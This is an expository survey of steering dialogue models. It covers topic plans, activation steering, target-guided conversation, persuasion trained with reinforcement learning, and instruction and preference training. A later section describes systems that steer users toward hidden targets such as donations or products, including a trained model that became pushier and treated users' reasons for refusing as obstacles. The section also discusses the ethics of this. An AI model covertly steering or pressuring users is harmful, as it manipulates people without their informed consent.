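One solution is to have the model choose topic words that fit the conversation before it writes the reply. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Enhanced Explainable Finetuning for Open-Domain Dialogues*, did this with 500,000 training conversations from the Chinese social network Weibo. Software labelled every message with its topical words, its emotions and its dialogue acts (what each sentence does, such as informing or asking). They fine-tuned a Chinese version of GPT-2 to label the user's message, then write a plan s for its own reply in the same format, then write the reply y. The probability of the last two steps is

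$$P(s, y \mid x) = P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, s)$$

A developer can replace the model's plan with their own. When the researchers supplied the labels from the real person's reply, 91.8% of the topical words appeared in the model's reply. When the model made its own plan, 13.1% of the person's words appeared, compared with 4.1% for a model fine-tuned without labels.

The model may have followed its plans despite the 13.1%, because a message can have many good replies and the person wrote only one of them. Still, the gap suggests that writing about given words is much easier than working out which words belong in the reply. The supplied words also came from a reply that already fitted the conversation, so the test doesn't cover a developer who wants to switch to an unrelated topic.

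Planning made the replies slightly more relevant. Raters gave them 2.20 for relevance and coherence on a three-point scale, compared with 2.13 for replies from a model without plans but with the same minimum reply length, and 2.27 for human replies.

### Adding a direction to the internal state

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts plug-and-play language models among the early methods of controlled generation, and notes that later researchers found more direct ways to steer a model. Activation steering needs no classifier while the model writes. It adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity. In the simplest version, researchers run the model on texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, and subtract the average hidden states:

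$$v = \text{mean}(h^{+}) - \text{mean}(h^{-}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The developer again chooses the strength α. The method takes far less computation than calculating gradients for every token, but according to the paper, a direction can have no effect on some inputs, or even the opposite effect.

A developer could instead ask for the topic in words. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 chat model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example of the kind of written instruction used in this test. The user asks how to make a cake, and the instruction asks the model to mention programming constructs even when they don't relate to the question. This tests whether a model can work a subject into its reply, not whether it can keep a conversation on that subject.

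A judge model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the user's request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply full of programming terms that ignored the cake would therefore score zero.

Written instructions scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.543 for the best steering method, which learned its direction through training, and 0.239 for the simple difference of averages. On the smaller Gemma model, the trained direction came close to the written instruction in one of the two layers tested (0.633 against 0.698). On the larger model, it scored at most 0.630, while written instructions scored about 1.07. Stronger steering always reduced relevance to the request, much as higher weights had turned the coffee reply into a list.

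Steering has improved since then. On AxBench, directions from sparse autoencoders (networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features) had scored only 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the features better and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. But LoRA itself had averaged only 0.615, well below written instructions.

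Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, addressed a different fault. If most of the example texts for a concept happen to share some other subject, the direction picks up that subject too. When the researchers took about 90% of the examples from one group of related topics, the score of an uncorrected direction fell by 46%. Their method keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. It calculates

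$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r \cdot \text{mean}(S_{\text{other}})$$

where each S is a matrix recording how widely the hidden states for a concept spread in every direction, and r sets the penalty for spread shared with other concepts. It then projects the steering direction onto the main directions of A. With the same skewed examples, this version lost only 12%.

This steering method beat every other one the researchers tested, but on AxBench's concepts it scored lower than a written instruction (0.84 to 1.03 on Gemma-2-9B). It did better than the instruction on emotions (89.4 to 76.7 out of 100) and personality traits (82.4 to 70.4). These comparisons somewhat favour steering, because the researchers picked the best of eleven steering strengths but used one fixed sentence as the instruction.

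*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar split. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a written instruction to Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, while the instruction scored 89.1. According to the paper, steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge that isn't active in the context. Discussing a topic also requires facts and vocabulary, which would explain why written instructions work better for setting topics.

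Steering could have an advantage in long conversations because the software applies it to every token, while an instruction at the start gets farther from the current reply. Xenos and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with five concepts and 30 conversations of 20 turns per method. They measured the share of replies that contained the concept at least minimally and were at least somewhat fluent. This share fell from 91% in the first three turns to 71% in the last three with a written instruction, and from 93% to 80% with steering.

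The instruction became less effective because replies stopped mentioning the concept, though all of them remained fluent. Steering kept the concept in 98% of replies, but fluency fell to 83%. The judge didn't rate relevance to the user's message after the first turn, so a reply about islands that ignored the question would have passed. For the same paper, people rated 296 single replies and found steered replies less relevant than unsteered ones. That study didn't include written instructions.

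Constant steering can also make a model repeat itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply. This share rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn in one setting but stayed below 5% in another.

*DIAL* (2026) combines a written instruction with adjustable strength. It starts from the model's next-token probabilities with the instruction and without it:

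$$\log P_\alpha = \log P_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,(\log P_{\text{with}} - \log P_{\text{without}}) + \text{constant}$$

By Bayes' rule, the bracket measures how strongly each token suggests that the model is following the instruction, so the model acts as its own classifier. Setting α = 1 gives the instruction its ordinary effect. Lower values weaken that effect and higher values strengthen it, but the text starts to lose coherence at around α = 2.

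Computing both sets of probabilities requires running the model twice for every token. The researchers therefore distilled the result into an adapter, as Madotto and colleagues had done, and Gemma-2-9B kept 96–99% of its normal speed. Each of those earlier adapters handled one topic or style, but this one takes the instruction as text, so a developer can change the instruction without retraining it.

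## Can a model steer a conversation to a chosen target?

Language models can steer a conversation to a chosen target quite reliably, but they often do it by changing the subject abruptly. In target-guided dialogue, the model has to reach a target that the user doesn't know about, and each step should feel natural. A control signal can push a single reply towards a subject, but the model also has to find a route to the target that suits whatever the user says.

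### Planning a path of keywords

Tang and colleagues built a system that learns from ordinary chats which keywords tend to follow one another. For each reply, it predicts likely keywords, uses a hand-written rule to discard those that don't lead towards the target, and looks for a reply that suits the best remaining keyword.

They tried several ways of predicting keywords. The simplest uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a keyword w_i appears after a keyword w_j than it does in general:

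$$\text{PMI}(w_i, w_j) = \log\frac{p(w_i \mid w_j)}{p(w_i)}$$

Suppose "music" is a keyword in 2% of all messages but in 10% of the messages that follow a mention of a party. The PMI is then log 5, or about 1.6. If the user's message has several keywords, the system adds their scores for each candidate and turns the totals into probabilities. PMI works poorly for pairs of words that never followed each other in the training chats.

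Another version uses a neural network that reads the whole conversation and gives each keyword a probability. The kernel method, which worked best, combines learning with word similarity. It takes the cosine similarity s between the embeddings of the current keyword and a candidate, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. It then passes s through a set of bell-shaped functions, whose standard form is

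$$k_m(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}\right)$$

Each function responds most strongly to similarities near its centre μ_m, and σ_m sets its width. A final layer learns how much weight to give each function. The system could learn, for example, that people usually move on to moderately similar words rather than near-synonyms, and then apply this pattern to word pairs it has never seen.

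Even the kernel method's top choice, out of more than 2,600 possible keywords, was among the keywords of the person's actual next message only 11.9% of the time. Most messages have many reasonable follow-ups and the system needs only one of them, so this low accuracy matters less than it might seem.

To move toward the target, the system requires each new keyword to be closer to it than the earlier ones, again measured by cosine similarity. In the researchers' example, the target is "dance" and the current keyword is "basketball", which has a similarity of 0.47 to the target. The system may move to "party" (0.62) but not to "sport", which is an obvious follow-up to "basketball" but no closer to "dance". It then picks the most probable of the allowed keywords, here "music".

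Finally, the system picks a reply from a stock of training messages. A neural network scores each message for how well it fits both the conversation and the chosen keyword. The reply doesn't have to contain the keyword, but 81% of the keywords chosen by the kernel method did appear in the replies.

The researchers ran 500 simulated conversations for each version, with a plain chat system playing the user, and 50 conversations with people. Smoothness is the average human rating out of 5.

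| System | Simulated success | Replies needed | Success with people | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, no target | 9.8% | 3.26 | 18% | 3.26 |
| Plain chat with the closeness rule | 67.2% | 6.56 | 66% | 3.24 |
| PMI | 47.4% | 5.12 | 52% | 3.00 |
| Neural network | 51.6% | 4.29 | 56% | 2.94 |
| Kernel method | 75.0% | 4.20 | 76% | 3.40 |

Plain chat rarely reached the target by chance, while the kernel method usually reached it. People rated the two about equally smooth. With 50 conversations per system, the difference between their ratings, 3.26 and 3.40, is too small to show that steering made the chats smoother, but there was no sign that it made them less smooth.

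Most of the improvement came from the rule. Adding it to the plain chat system, without any keyword prediction, raised success from 9.8% to 67.2%, though that version took longer to reach the target. When people compared it directly with the kernel method, 34% preferred the kernel method, 26% preferred the plain system with the rule, and 40% had no preference.

### Saying the word is not the same as reaching the subject

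The kernel system's conversation with the target word "listen" counted as a success because the word appeared, but the system's replies had stopped following from the user's messages well before the final one about classical music. When the user said they read comics, the system replied that it didn't have a TV. When the user said that watching animation was fun, it asked what position they played.

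The system's keywords went from "sound" to "book", "TV" and "play" before reaching "listen". The closeness rule compares words with the target, so a reply can satisfy it while ignoring the user. The success measure doesn't require the user to show any interest either, and this user never mentioned music.

### Finding better routes between keywords

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Knowledge Routing Network For Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation*, tried to make the steps between keywords more natural by allowing only transitions that had occurred in the training chats. They also applied the closeness rule again to the reply itself, which had to contain either the predicted keyword or a word closer to the target. This addressed a fault in the earlier system, which could select the target as its keyword, retrieve a reply that didn't contain it, and then get stuck repeating itself.

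In simulated conversations on the earlier data, the new system reached 89.0% of its targets, compared with 62.6% for the kernel method when Qin and colleagues reran it. They also built a Chinese dataset from Weibo. In 50 conversations with people using that dataset, the new system reached the target 88% of the time and the kernel method 58%, with smoothness ratings of 3.22 and 2.48, respectively.

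Some of this advantage may have come from a mistake. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Keyword-Guided Neural Conversational Model* that the released code built its list of permitted transitions from the test conversations as well as the training ones. They fixed this before making their own comparison.

Zhong and colleagues also doubted that keywords from successive messages were a good guide to natural transitions. People who checked more than 600 pairs of these keywords judged about 70% irrelevant. In one chat, "friends" was paired with "ride" only because the words appeared in successive messages.

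Their own system therefore uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that links concepts such as having lunch and food. It considers only keywords that ConceptNet links directly to the current ones, and measures the distance to the target along the links, counting strong links as short. In one simulated conversation, the system moved from a party to the band Pearl Jam, then to a school jazz band, and finally to the target, music. When the researchers replaced distance in ConceptNet with similarity between embeddings, the success rate fell from 28.9% to 22.3%.

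The researchers counted only the exact target word because they had found synonyms unreliable, which partly explains these low success rates. Under this stricter measure, the kernel method succeeded in 20.7% of simulated conversations and Qin and colleagues' corrected system in 25.6%. The researchers had also filtered the training data, which may explain some of the drop. The kernel method has scored 75.0%, 62.6% and 20.7% in three papers that used versions of the same chats, so success rates from different papers are nearly impossible to compare.

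Both of the newer systems usually managed to choose the target as their keyword, but then often couldn't find a stored reply that contained it. This was the main remaining obstacle, and a model that writes its own replies doesn't face it.

### Language models that arrive too soon

*Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compares ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna-13B with TopKG, an earlier system fine-tuned for the task, on easy and hard targets. The two language models were told the target and shown one example conversation in the prompt. Each system talked with a simulated user, and people rated the coherence of 100 whole conversations per method from 0 to 2.

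| System | Success, easy | Success, hard | Coherence, easy | Coherence, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopKG | 48.9% | 27.3% | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.7% | 65.0% | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| Vicuna-13B with planning | 72.3% | 59.8% | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| ChatGPT | 96.3% | 93.5% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT with planning | 95.9% | 92.1% | 1.20 | 1.14 |

ChatGPT nearly always reached the target, taking a little over two turns on average. It did this by bringing up the target almost immediately, and people found its conversations much less coherent than TopKG's.

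The versions with planning used a prompt that had the model describe the current state of the conversation and choose the next topic before replying. Planning made both models' conversations more coherent, though ChatGPT still did worse than TopKG. Vicuna with planning was more coherent than TopKG and reached more targets.

ChatGPT scored higher than TopKG on an automatic measure of coherence (0.42 to 0.31 on easy targets), but people ranked TopKG higher. The measure compared each reply only with the message before it. A reply can share words with that message and still change the direction of the conversation, so people need to read the whole conversation to judge a transition.

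### Targets that suit the user

A single target word only roughly captures what a teacher or a shop would want from a conversation. *Target-oriented Proactive Dialogue Systems with Personalization* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a target as a dialogue act paired with a topic, such as recommending the film *King of Comedy*. The model has to recommend the film, not just mention it, preferably in a way that suits the person it is talking to.

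To produce training data, the researchers had three copies of ChatGPT talk to each other. One played a user with a profile, such as an age range and favourite films, and a personality described by five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. Another played an enthusiast who had to lead the user to the target. The enthusiast received the user's profile but not the personality, since people can't usually know a stranger's personality in advance. The software also repeated the enthusiast's instructions at every round to keep it directed at the target.

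The third copy was a moderator that ended the conversation when the user accepted the recommendation and the other speaker stopped taking the initiative, when the user rejected the recommendation for a second time, or when the conversation reached the maximum length. The moderator sometimes misjudged whether the target had been met.

TopDial, the resulting collection, contains 18,009 conversations with 501 targets. After fine-tuning on TopDial, the language model Alpaca-7B reached the target 85.0% of the time, compared with 48.8% after fine-tuning on the same amount of the older data that had supplied the targets. The researchers drew half of the test from each collection, so the scores didn't simply reflect similarity to TopDial. But ChatGPT had played the users, and real people may be harder to steer toward a target such as a film.

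Later systems plan several moves ahead. *Pseudo-Siamese Network for Planning in Target-Oriented Proactive Dialogues* (2026) plans one path forwards from the conversation and another backwards from the target, then combines them into one path for a language model to follow. Planning backwards helps avoid moves that look natural now but don't lead to the target.

*Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* presents a small model (0.3 billion parameters) that revises its plan at every turn. It uses the conversation, the target, the user's profile and relevant facts to predict "intent keywords" for the next three or four turns. Each one combines an action with a topic. A predicted sequence might be to recommend the song "Piano of Sorrow", play it, and then say goodbye. The model condenses these predictions into a single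 guide for its next reply.

The other part, scenario modelling, turns the profile and the facts into a bias b, which the model adds to its scores for every word in the vocabulary:

$$P(\text{next word}) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Here h is the model's internal state, W converts it into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A user's taste in music can therefore make some words slightly more likely throughout a reply.

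The researchers compared this design with much larger models on English recommendation conversations. Word overlap measures how closely a model's replies match those in the recorded conversations.

| Model | Targets missed | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, prompted | 3.8% | 26.5 |
| Qwen-3B, fine-tuned | 33.7% | 43.1 |
| LLaMA-3B, fine-tuned | 40.3% | 44.3 |
| New 0.3B model | 19.8% | 44.9 |

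The paper concludes that Qwen-32B forces the target abruptly, while the new model balances reaching the target with keeping the conversation natural. That would fit the 2023 human ratings of ChatGPT, but low word overlap is weak evidence for it, because a prompted model that hasn't learned the style of these conversations will use different words even when its reply is good. People compared the new model only with the plain fine-tuned T5 model it started from. On familiar subjects, they found the new model more coherent in 24.4% of cases and less coherent in 1.8%, with ties in the rest.

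Planning ahead seems to help a model reach the target. On similar conversations in Chinese, removing the intent keywords raised the share of missed targets from 17.1% to 24.5%. Removing the scenario part barely changed that share, but the model used fewer of the available facts. On unfamiliar subjects in English, the full model missed slightly more targets than plain T5 (23.7% versus 22.1%), so the benefit doesn't always carry over.

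### Does reasoning make a model better at steering?

*ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan et al., 2025) tested 22 language models in 328 situations, including recommendation, persuasion and help with a computer problem. In one task, the model chose a target and the steps towards it. In the other, it was given a target and steps, and had up to six turns to guide a simulated user to the target. The user could be easy, moderately easy or hard to persuade. GPT-4o played the user and scored the results from 1 to 10.

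Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering made better plans but were generally no better at guiding the user. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the planning score from 6.05 to 6.51 and lowered the guidance score from 8.50 to 8.38. In the transcripts, the Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to put several steps of the plan into their opening message when reasoning was switched on, which may explain the small losses in guidance. Some models also printed labels such as "sub-target 1". Reasoning did help some models with users who were hard to persuade, because the longer messages offered more personal advice and examples.

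Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, introduced its steps gradually with or without reasoning, and had the best average guidance score (9.01 without reasoning). On a smaller sample, withholding the target lowered its score from 8.92 to 7.98, and that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 8.15 to 6.05. Stronger models are apparently better at working out where a conversation should go.

### Training on the outcome

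A model can also plan by simulating possible conversations before it replies. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025) does this with nested rollout policy adaptation, a search method that plays out many sequences of moves and gradually favours those that did best. *UP-NRPA* (2026) adds a profile of the user to this kind of search. In conversations where the model asks for a donation, UP-NRPA scores a refusal as −1, a neutral response as −0.5, a positive inclination as 0.1 and an agreement as 1. This target is more meaningful than a word because the model gets no credit for just mentioning the charity.

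In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to haggle over prices as the buyer, give emotional support, and persuade simulated users to donate. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies, and training makes the ones that led to higher rewards more likely. The simulated user has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which can move towards or away from the model's goal.

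At each turn, the model first chooses a strategy k and then writes a message u. A good strategy can fail because of clumsy wording, so the researchers separate the two effects:

$$Q(x,k,u) - V(x) = \big[U(x,k) - V(x)\big] + \big[Q(x,k,u) - U(x,k)\big]$$

V is the expected final reward in situation x before the model chooses anything, U is the expected reward once it has chosen a strategy, and Q is the expected reward once it has also written the message. In an invented example, V is 0.40, U is 0.50 and Q is 0.35, so the strategy raised the expected reward by 0.10 and the wording lowered it by 0.15. Training can then encourage the strategy and discourage the wording, whereas training on the overall change of −0.05 would discourage both. To estimate these values, the software returns to saved points in a conversation, tries two strategies with two wordings each, and continues every version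 to the end.

Training raised the share of simulated users who agreed to donate from 42% to 46%, compared with 45% for the best method based on the far stronger GPT-5.5. The haggling score rose from 0.440 to 0.491, about level with the best GPT-5.5 result (0.489). When the researchers trained without separating strategy from wording, the donation rate fell to 38%. Each task had only 100 test scenarios, so a four-point gain could be chance. The same DeepSeek model also played the users and judged the outcomes.

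Five graduate students compared the trained model's conversations with those of three GPT-5.5 systems. They rated the model more persuasive than all three when asking for donations, but less natural than ordinary GPT-5.5 in both donation and haggling conversations. The trade-off between reaching the target and sounding natural therefore remained, even with a much better model of the user. Training also made the model pushier when it asked for donations, raising the share of its strategies that pressed for a commitment from 25.8% to 33.6%.

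### Should the user know the target?

People usually discount a salesperson's advice because they know what the salesperson wants. Someone who tells a dialogue model they are tired and ends up hearing about e-books has no warning that the model is steering toward a target. Smoother transitions make the steering harder to notice, which strengthens this objection.

Steering is more effective when the model adapts to the user. *UP-NRPA* sorts the ways people resist a request for a donation into types, such as doubting the organisation, arguing back, asking for information and saying they prefer another charity. Some of these are good reasons to refuse, but a planner rewarded only for donations has to treat them all as obstacles.

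One defence of steering conversations is that good teachers and therapists do it too. Tang and colleagues list education and psychotherapy among the possible uses. A tutor who gave the answer at the start would spoil the exercise. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* includes a test in which the model gives hints to students. A therapist may also have reasons not to say where a question is leading.

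This defence justifies hiding how a conversation will be steered only if the person knows its purpose. A student knows the lesson is meant to teach them something, a patient has agreed to treatment, and either can leave if they no longer want it. A person who thinks they are just chatting has not agreed to hear a recommendation, which may serve the company more than them.

Developers could instead disclose the aim. Wang and colleagues recommend rules on which targets a system may have, and say users should know that they are talking to a bot. This would prevent the system from posing as a human, but it wouldn't reveal the target. A film service could also say at the start that its assistant will suggest something from the catalogue. The assistant could still lead up to a particular film gradually, but users could take the service's aim into account when the assistant praises it.

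Experimenters have a practical reason to hide the target that a public service doesn't have. If test users knew that the target was "dance", they could just say the word, and the result would reveal little about the model. Tang and colleagues showed people the target after the conversation so that they could judge whether the system had reached it. None of the experiments described here compared users who knew the target with users who didn't, so it is unclear how much less often a system would succeed if it disclosed its target.

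The loss might be large for persuasion, and that would be a reason for concern about the undisclosed version. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the risk of undue influence and don't claim their system is ready for real users.

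## How do instruction tuning and preference training make a model pursue the user's goal?

Instruction tuning teaches a model to act on a goal stated in ordinary words, and preference training pushes it towards the replies that people think serve that goal best. Both usually assess one reply at a time, so they do little to encourage a model to ask what the user is trying to do, because a question rarely looks as good as a full answer.

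### Stating the goal in plain words

Instruction tuning uses the same reply-only loss as other fine-tuning, but a request is a more reliable guide to the reply than Blender's topic line. Someone writes each reply to meet the request, so nearly every detail of the request helps the model predict the reply.

Plain words can also express more than a control code. A code for sport can only set the topic to sport, but a user can write, "Let's talk about chess, but quiz me instead of lecturing me, and leave computers out of it." To follow a combination of instructions it has never seen, the model must have learned to follow instructions in general.

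In *InstructDial*, Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022) tested whether dialogue models can learn to follow instructions. They rewrote 48 dialogue tasks from 59 existing datasets as written instructions, with several wordings for each. To keep the model from guessing the task from the look of the data, they added exercises that required it to pick the instruction matching a given input and output. They then fine-tuned BART0, a 406-million-parameter model already trained on instructions for general language tasks, and tested it on dialogue tasks held out of training. The table gives its accuracy.

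| Task not seen in training | BART0 | After InstructDial | Same training, no instructions | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most relevant of four replies | 22.2% | 66.7% | 23.0% | 57.5% |
| Begin a reply with a given phrase | 4.2% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 16.5% |
| Answer a question within a conversation | 58.5% | 59.5% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| Identify how two speakers are related | 6.3% | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
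| Check a reply against evidence | 33.7% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 37.3% |

The small model beat GPT-3, which is more than 400 times larger, on four of the five tasks. Instructions helped most with choosing a relevant reply, where the model trained without them did no better than chance. They helped much less when the task was to begin a reply with a given phrase, apparently because the phrase and the task name, which the model without instructions still received, were nearly enough.

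When the model had to write a reply from background facts, its word overlap with the reference reply was higher without instructions (30.1) than with them (27.8), although Gupta and colleagues write that removing the instructions hurt every task. The model also learned something narrower than a general ability to follow instructions. Its accuracy on the given-phrase task ranged from 49.8% to 62.3% depending on how the same instruction was worded, and it couldn't *end* a reply with a given phrase until it had trained on a few examples.

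A general instruction such as "reply to this conversation" hardly narrows down what to write. In *Context-dependent Instruction Tuning for Dialogue Response Generation*, Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2023) found that fixed, InstructDial-style instructions raised the word overlap between a small model's replies and people's replies only from 0.455 to 0.457. When the model first wrote its own instruction for each point in the conversation, the overlap rose to 0.470. Instructions that the researchers derived from the real reply raised it to 0.561, though they partly revealed that reply. The model found it easier to follow a specific aim than to work out what the aim should be, as with the topic plans tested on Weibo.

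### InstructGPT's three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined instruction tuning with preference training to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and about 40 contractors supplied the example responses and preference judgments.

In the first stage, contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these responses. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Every ranking yields a set of pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt x and a response y and produces a single number, r(x, y). For one pair, its loss is

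$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where y_w is the response the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that people prefer y_w. If the rewards are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13, but if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference matters, so the reward has no natural zero.

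In the third stage, the model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training, π_SFT is the model from the first stage, and β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_SFT. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. The final version was also trained on some ordinary pretraining text to limit the drop in performance on other tasks.

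Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples to make it follow instructions. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt. Contractors also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

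The source of the instructions mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to this model's 78% of the time. Public collections contained many tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted the model to write text or suggest ideas.

These results helped establish the method, but they provide little evidence about conversation. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts in the comparison data. The contractors also had to guess what each customer meant, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

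### Why single-reply rewards discourage questions

During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each episode ended after the model received a prompt, wrote one response and was rewarded for it. If that response was a clarifying question, the reward could not include credit for the better answer the question would have made possible.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that chat models often guess at one meaning of an ambiguous request because annotators see only the next reply. Such an annotator may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a clarifying question. Their explanation is speculative but plausible, and they tested a remedy.

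Their simulated annotators first answered each clarifying question, then saw the model's next reply, and only then stated a preference. If a question and a direct answer did equally well, the direct answer won. To train on these preferences, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

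This is the same as the reward-model loss, except that the reward is how much more probable a response is under the model being trained than under π_ref, a fixed earlier version of the model.

The researchers measured how well the final answers to factual questions, many of them ambiguous, matched the answers different users expected. Three base models trained this way to ask clarifying questions scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9. They scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when an existing reward model, built from judgments of single replies, chose between the clarifying questions. The comparison favours the new method because that method set preferences by checking against known correct answers, as the test did.

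Those models always asked a question. When the Llama 2 version could choose between asking and answering, it scored only 24.3, compared with about 21 for a model that never asked, so it was evidently harder to learn when to ask a question than what to ask.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations about writing documents, programming and mathematics. To score a candidate reply m, the software has the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, scores the result, and estimates the average over possible continuations:

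$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(h, m, \text{future} \mid g)\big]$$

Here h is the conversation so far and g is the user's goal. The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, knows the goal, but the model in training doesn't. The score for a conversation t has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(t, g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + J(t)$$

S measures how well the final document, program or answer meets the goal. The middle term penalises long conversations, and J is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

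In one test case, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One reply gave a full program based on several guesses, and the other asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program. A score based only on the task gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. An evaluation that included the next two or three turns clearly favoured the question.

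Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward and compared it with the original model, run with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

| Task | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained on future turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document (word overlap with the target) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

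The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is the average relative improvement over the prompted model. The absolute gains were 1.8 to 4 points. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with one of the three versions, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

The training also made the model ask needless questions. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Some people in the study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

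### An invented example over four turns

A user might write, "Help me with Spanish for my trip." The model could list fifty travel phrases or ask, "What will you need to do in Spanish?" A judge who sees only that reply might give the list 0.8 and the question 0.4 (invented scores), so ordinary preference training would favour the list.

Suppose the user needs to order safe meals for a child with a nut allergy. If the model replies with the list, the user has to explain what is missing, and has half of the phrases they need by the fourth turn. If the model asks the question instead, the user mentions the allergy immediately and has nearly all of the phrases by then. The table shows both conversations' scores under CollabLLM's formula, with λ set to 0.1 per thousand tokens.

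| First reply | Goal reached | Length penalty | Judge's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Clarifying question | 0.90 | −0.12 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

Other users really do just want a list. Suppose that with them the list earns 1.55 and the question 1.33, because the question only delays the answer. If a share p of users have a special need, asking is better when

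$$1.48p + 1.33(1-p) > 0.80p + 1.55(1-p)$$

which holds when p is above about 0.24. The right behaviour therefore depends on who the simulated users are. If nearly all of them have an unstated need, the model will learn to ask too often.

### Does the training work with real users?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small Qwen model on whole conversations of up to five turns, varying only the simulated user. In one version, an ordinary chat model played the user; in another, a model fine-tuned on real people's messages to ChatGPT did. Judge models, which could see the user's goal, scored each conversation from 0 to 10.

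The researchers then had 283 people write with two of the assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time.

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score, rescaled to 100, from 68.5 to 88.5 when the same simulator played the user. With the realistic simulator, that assistant scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with the realistic user scored 82.5. The first assistant had apparently learned to do well with one unusually cooperative simulated user.

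This is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing user and improved people's experience. The two projects differed in the size of the assistant, the reward and the way people gave their opinions, and any of these could explain the different results. I put more weight on the newer study's comparison between simulators because it changed only the simulator.

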